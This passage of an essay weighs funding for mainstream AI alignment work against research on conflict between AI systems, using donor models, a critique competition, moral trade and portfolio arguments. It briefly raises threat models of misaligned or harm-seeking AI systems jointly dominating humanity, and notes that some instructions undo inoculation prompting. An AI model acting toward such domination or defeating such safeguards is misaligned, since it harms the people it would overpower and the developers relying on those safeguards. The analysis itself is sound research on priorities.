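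The distinction helps show where each priority is weak. For a downside-focused person, preventing human disempowerment is doubtful as an outcome, because it is unclear whether humans or a misaligned AI system would cause more suffering in space. Reducing conflict between AI systems looks better, but peace between them would still be dangerous if they jointly dominated everyone else. Having fewer AI systems that enjoy causing harm may be the most robust outcome, since people with almost any values would welcome it.

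Implementation is harder to be confident about. Inoculation prompting has an excellent aim, but it could have left developers worse off if they had relied on it and relaxed their other precautions before researchers found that some instructions undo it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how its own proposals could backfire and when it is safe to act on them, and calls this research "strategic readiness". This is a sensible precaution, but it can't fully answer DiGiovanni's argument, because researchers can only examine the ways of backfiring that somebody has thought of.

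### Replies to the unawareness argument

A popular reply is that if we have no idea whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall, we should treat them as cancelling out and decide based on the effects we can estimate. DiGiovanni objects that each newly discovered consideration should change what we expect of those still undiscovered, so they would no longer cancel out exactly. One reader answered that this is helpful, because we can then correct our estimates in the direction each discovery suggests. DiGiovanni replied that the discoveries point in several directions and nobody knows how to weigh them.

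Another reader thought the argument made no practical difference, because if we are clueless, we have no guidance on what to do and may as well do whatever would be right if we weren't. That reasoning works if cluelessness leaves every option tied at zero. But DiGiovanni thinks that people who are clueless about total consequences should give more weight to their other values, which might lead them to something quite different from AI research.

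*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues that a question can be hard without being hopeless. Someone who hasn't yet reached a conclusion can stay open to finding one, whereas accepting cluelessness means claiming that nobody can realistically form a reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigate. This seems right as a warning against giving up on research, but it is less useful to a donor who has to decide this year, because the possibility of finding an answer later doesn't help them choose which project to fund now.

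*The Train to Arbitraryland*, an essay by Jim Buhler, questions where the argument for suspending judgement stops. We trust our best guesses about whether to take a new job, although we are unaware of many of the consequences. If we should suspend judgement about the whole cosmos, our guesses must stop being good enough somewhere between the two, but it is unclear where. DiGiovanni's test is whether the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Both priorities do badly on that test. In the model, changing *b* from 0.4 to −0.5 lowers the threshold from 80 to 8, and nobody has strong grounds for either value of *b*.

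In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument. It received 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). Elliott Thornley won by arguing that we can rule out an option if no reasonable set of probabilities makes it the best choice, even if we don't know which set is correct. Under standard assumptions, some random mixture of other options has a higher expected value than that option under every reasonable set.

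A donor with a weight of 60 can use the same idea. Suppose that either mainstream work prevents some of the worst outcomes and conflict research backfires, or the reverse is true.

| Option | Conflict research backfires | Mainstream work backfires | Both backfire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream work | 34 | −20 | −20 |
| Conflict research | −10 | 32 | −10 |
| Half to each | 12 | 6 | −15 |
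| Keep the money | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the last column is impossible, giving half to each kind of work beats keeping the money in both remaining cases, so the donor should give even without knowing which kind backfires. But if both could backfire together, keeping the money would be best if they did, and Thornley's argument no longer rules it out. A split protects a donor only to the extent that the two kinds of work backfire in different circumstances.

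Clifton, one of the judges, liked the argument but thought it gave only weak support to the options that survive, because an option can be best under one set of probabilities and terrible under another. He gave the example of working for a relatively responsible AI company. Some reasonable probabilities might favour staying, while others might favour leaving to campaign for a pause.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed that preferences should come in degrees. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. At a weight of 60, the midpoint is 11 for conflict research and 7 for mainstream work, and the half-widths are 21 and 27. The score is 4/48, or about 0.08 in favour of conflict research, where a score of 1 would mean that the ranges only just touch. Clifton objected that the ends of such ranges are hopelessly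 fuzzy. The example supports his objection, because if the lowest plausible value of *d* were −0.4 instead of −0.2, the midpoint for conflict research would drop to 5 and the measure would favour mainstream work.

The other second-placed essay defended a version of bracketing, which means basing decisions only on the consequences we aren't clueless about. DiGiovanni thinks this would arguably favour causes that help people soon. Of the two priorities compared here, it probably favours the mainstream one. Preventing a catastrophe in the next few decades would save people who are alive now, so the case for doing so doesn't rest entirely on the far future. Most of the victims CLR is concerned about would live in the far future, if they ever exist.

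The judges withheld a further prize of up to $50,000, and Aldred and Tremlett report that the entries didn't significantly change the judges' minds. This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and Clifton had worked with him at CLR. But it does show that people who know the debate well haven't found a reply they all accept.

DiGiovanni points out that even people who reject the argument should work out where it fails. Someone who thinks we should make a best guess about total consequences has to include the strange considerations, such as what aliens might do, because leaving them out would also be a guess. Someone who trusts only cautious measures might save money until the situation is clearer. Neither could justify their choice of priority just by putting convenient numbers into the threshold formula.

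### Moral uncertainty and trade

Many people aren't sure how much weight suffering deserves. Averaging the possible weights is as unreliable for one uncertain donor as it is for a divided public, because the result depends on the unit used. For a donor split evenly between weights of 1 and 100, the average is well above the threshold of 16 when calculated in units of happiness (50.5), but well below it when calculated in units of suffering (about 2).

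Because the choice of unit can decide the result, it may be better to imagine representatives of the two views bargaining, as in Gloor's parliament. Each starts with half the budget, and they look for a deal that both prefer to that split. Bargaining also works between people with different values. Brian Tomasik, one of the first writers on s-risks, has long argued that they usually do better by compromising than by competing for control of the future.

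For example, suppose an upside-focused donor with a weight of 1 and a downside-focused donor with a weight of 100 have equal budgets. The upside-focused donor is about to fund an alignment project with *a* at 10 and *b* at −0.5. A more careful version would avoid near misses, with *a* at 9 and *b* at 0. Switching to it would lower the project's value from 9.5 to 9 for the upside-focused donor and raise it from −40 to 9 for the downside-focused donor.

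In return, the downside-focused donor can move a tenth of their own budget from conflict research to the careful project. They lose 4.3 units by doing so, and the upside-focused donor gains 0.65. Over the whole exchange, the upside-focused donor gains 0.15 units and the downside-focused donor gains 44.7, without either changing the other's mind about ethics.

A deal like this requires trust, because a project could claim to be careful without being so. It also requires a version of the project that removes most of the danger while reducing *a* only slightly. If avoiding near misses reduced *a* from 10 to 5, the upside-focused donor would lose 4.5 units, and a tenth of the other donor's budget would be far too little to compensate for that.

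The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has proposed a more speculative reason to compromise, called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains distant agents who reason much as we do. Our choices are then evidence about theirs, and by taking their values into account we gain evidence that they are taking ours into account. Someone who accepts this would try to serve a compromise among many agents' values. CLR infers that it would then matter much more that AI systems, even aligned ones, can cooperate with agents whose values differ from theirs. This would raise the value of cooperation research for upside-focused people as well. However, the argument depends on disputed views about rational choice and on guesses about the values of agents we can't observe.

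### Comparative advantage

People can also trade work. Suppose a downside-focused engineer could produce 10 units of progress on alignment in a year, or 1 unit on conflict. An upside-focused game theorist could produce 3 units on alignment or 4 on conflict. If each works on their own priority, the total is 3 units on alignment and 1 on conflict. If they swap, the total is 10 units on alignment and 4 on conflict.

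A researcher's motivation is part of their skill, as Gloor acknowledges, so swaps won't always work this well. Someone who doesn't care much about s-risks might let a project drift towards whatever journals or employers reward. But the engineer in this example would have to lose nine tenths of their productivity on alignment before they were only as productive there as on conflict, so modest differences in enthusiasm wouldn't cancel the gain from swapping.

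Gloor also thinks people should usually act to greatly benefit values they don't share if this takes little sacrifice, and avoid greatly harming those values if this takes a reasonable sacrifice. He compares this to parents who want many children and have a duty to take reasonable precautions so that none of them ends up predictably unhappy. Likewise, people who want a vast and flourishing future owe some care to those who might suffer in it. This gives mainstream longtermists a reason to fund some work on s-risks even if they don't give suffering a high weight.

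### Why not undermine the other side?

For a donor with a weight of 60 who believes that *b* is −0.5, mainstream work is worth −20. On a crude calculation, this donor should obstruct it. Gloor firmly rejects that conclusion, and his reasons apply to disagreements about facts as well as values.

He imagines two altruists who both think that creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering. One is optimistic about the future, while the other has become pessimistic after reading some new arguments. They talk it over and still disagree. If the pessimist starts sabotaging the optimist's work, the optimist has just as good a reason to retaliate, even though they share the same values. A rule that permits sabotage whenever someone's estimate is negative would set people against each other within every group that shares values.

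The calculations support his view too. If *b* is really 0.4, the project the donor obstructs is worth 34 units by the donor's own values. Sabotage would also destroy the trust that makes deals possible, and the downside-focused donor in the earlier example stood to gain 44.7 units from a deal. Because downside-focused longtermists are a small minority, they have more to lose than most from a general breakdown of cooperation.

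### When to fund both

In the threshold model, all the money should go to whichever priority does more good per dollar, because the tenth million does as much good as the first. If returns diminish, splitting the money can do more good. Suppose that both priorities have logarithmic returns, and that doubling the resources for mainstream work does nine times as much good as doubling the resources for conflict research. The best division of a shared budget is then nine to one, so even someone who considers mainstream work far more valuable per doubling should want a tenth of the money to go to conflict research. Conflict research currently receives well below a tenth of AI safety funding.

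This conclusion applies to the community's total spending. A small donor can't noticeably change either field's returns, so if they are willing to act on expected value, they should give everything to the field that is further below its ideal share. A large foundation can change the returns in both fields, so it has more reason to split its grants. A small donor might still split a gift to limit the damage if one kind of work backfires, though this would lower the gift's expected value.

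A mixed portfolio does worse than mainstream work alone if alignment research prevents more of the worst outcomes per dollar than conflict research does, even when conflict research has very little money. It also does worse if conflict research needs a certain number of experienced people before it achieves anything, and the community funds fewer than that. In that case, the options are to fund enough researchers to test the field properly or to fund none, and giving it a token tenth of the portfolio could be the worst choice.
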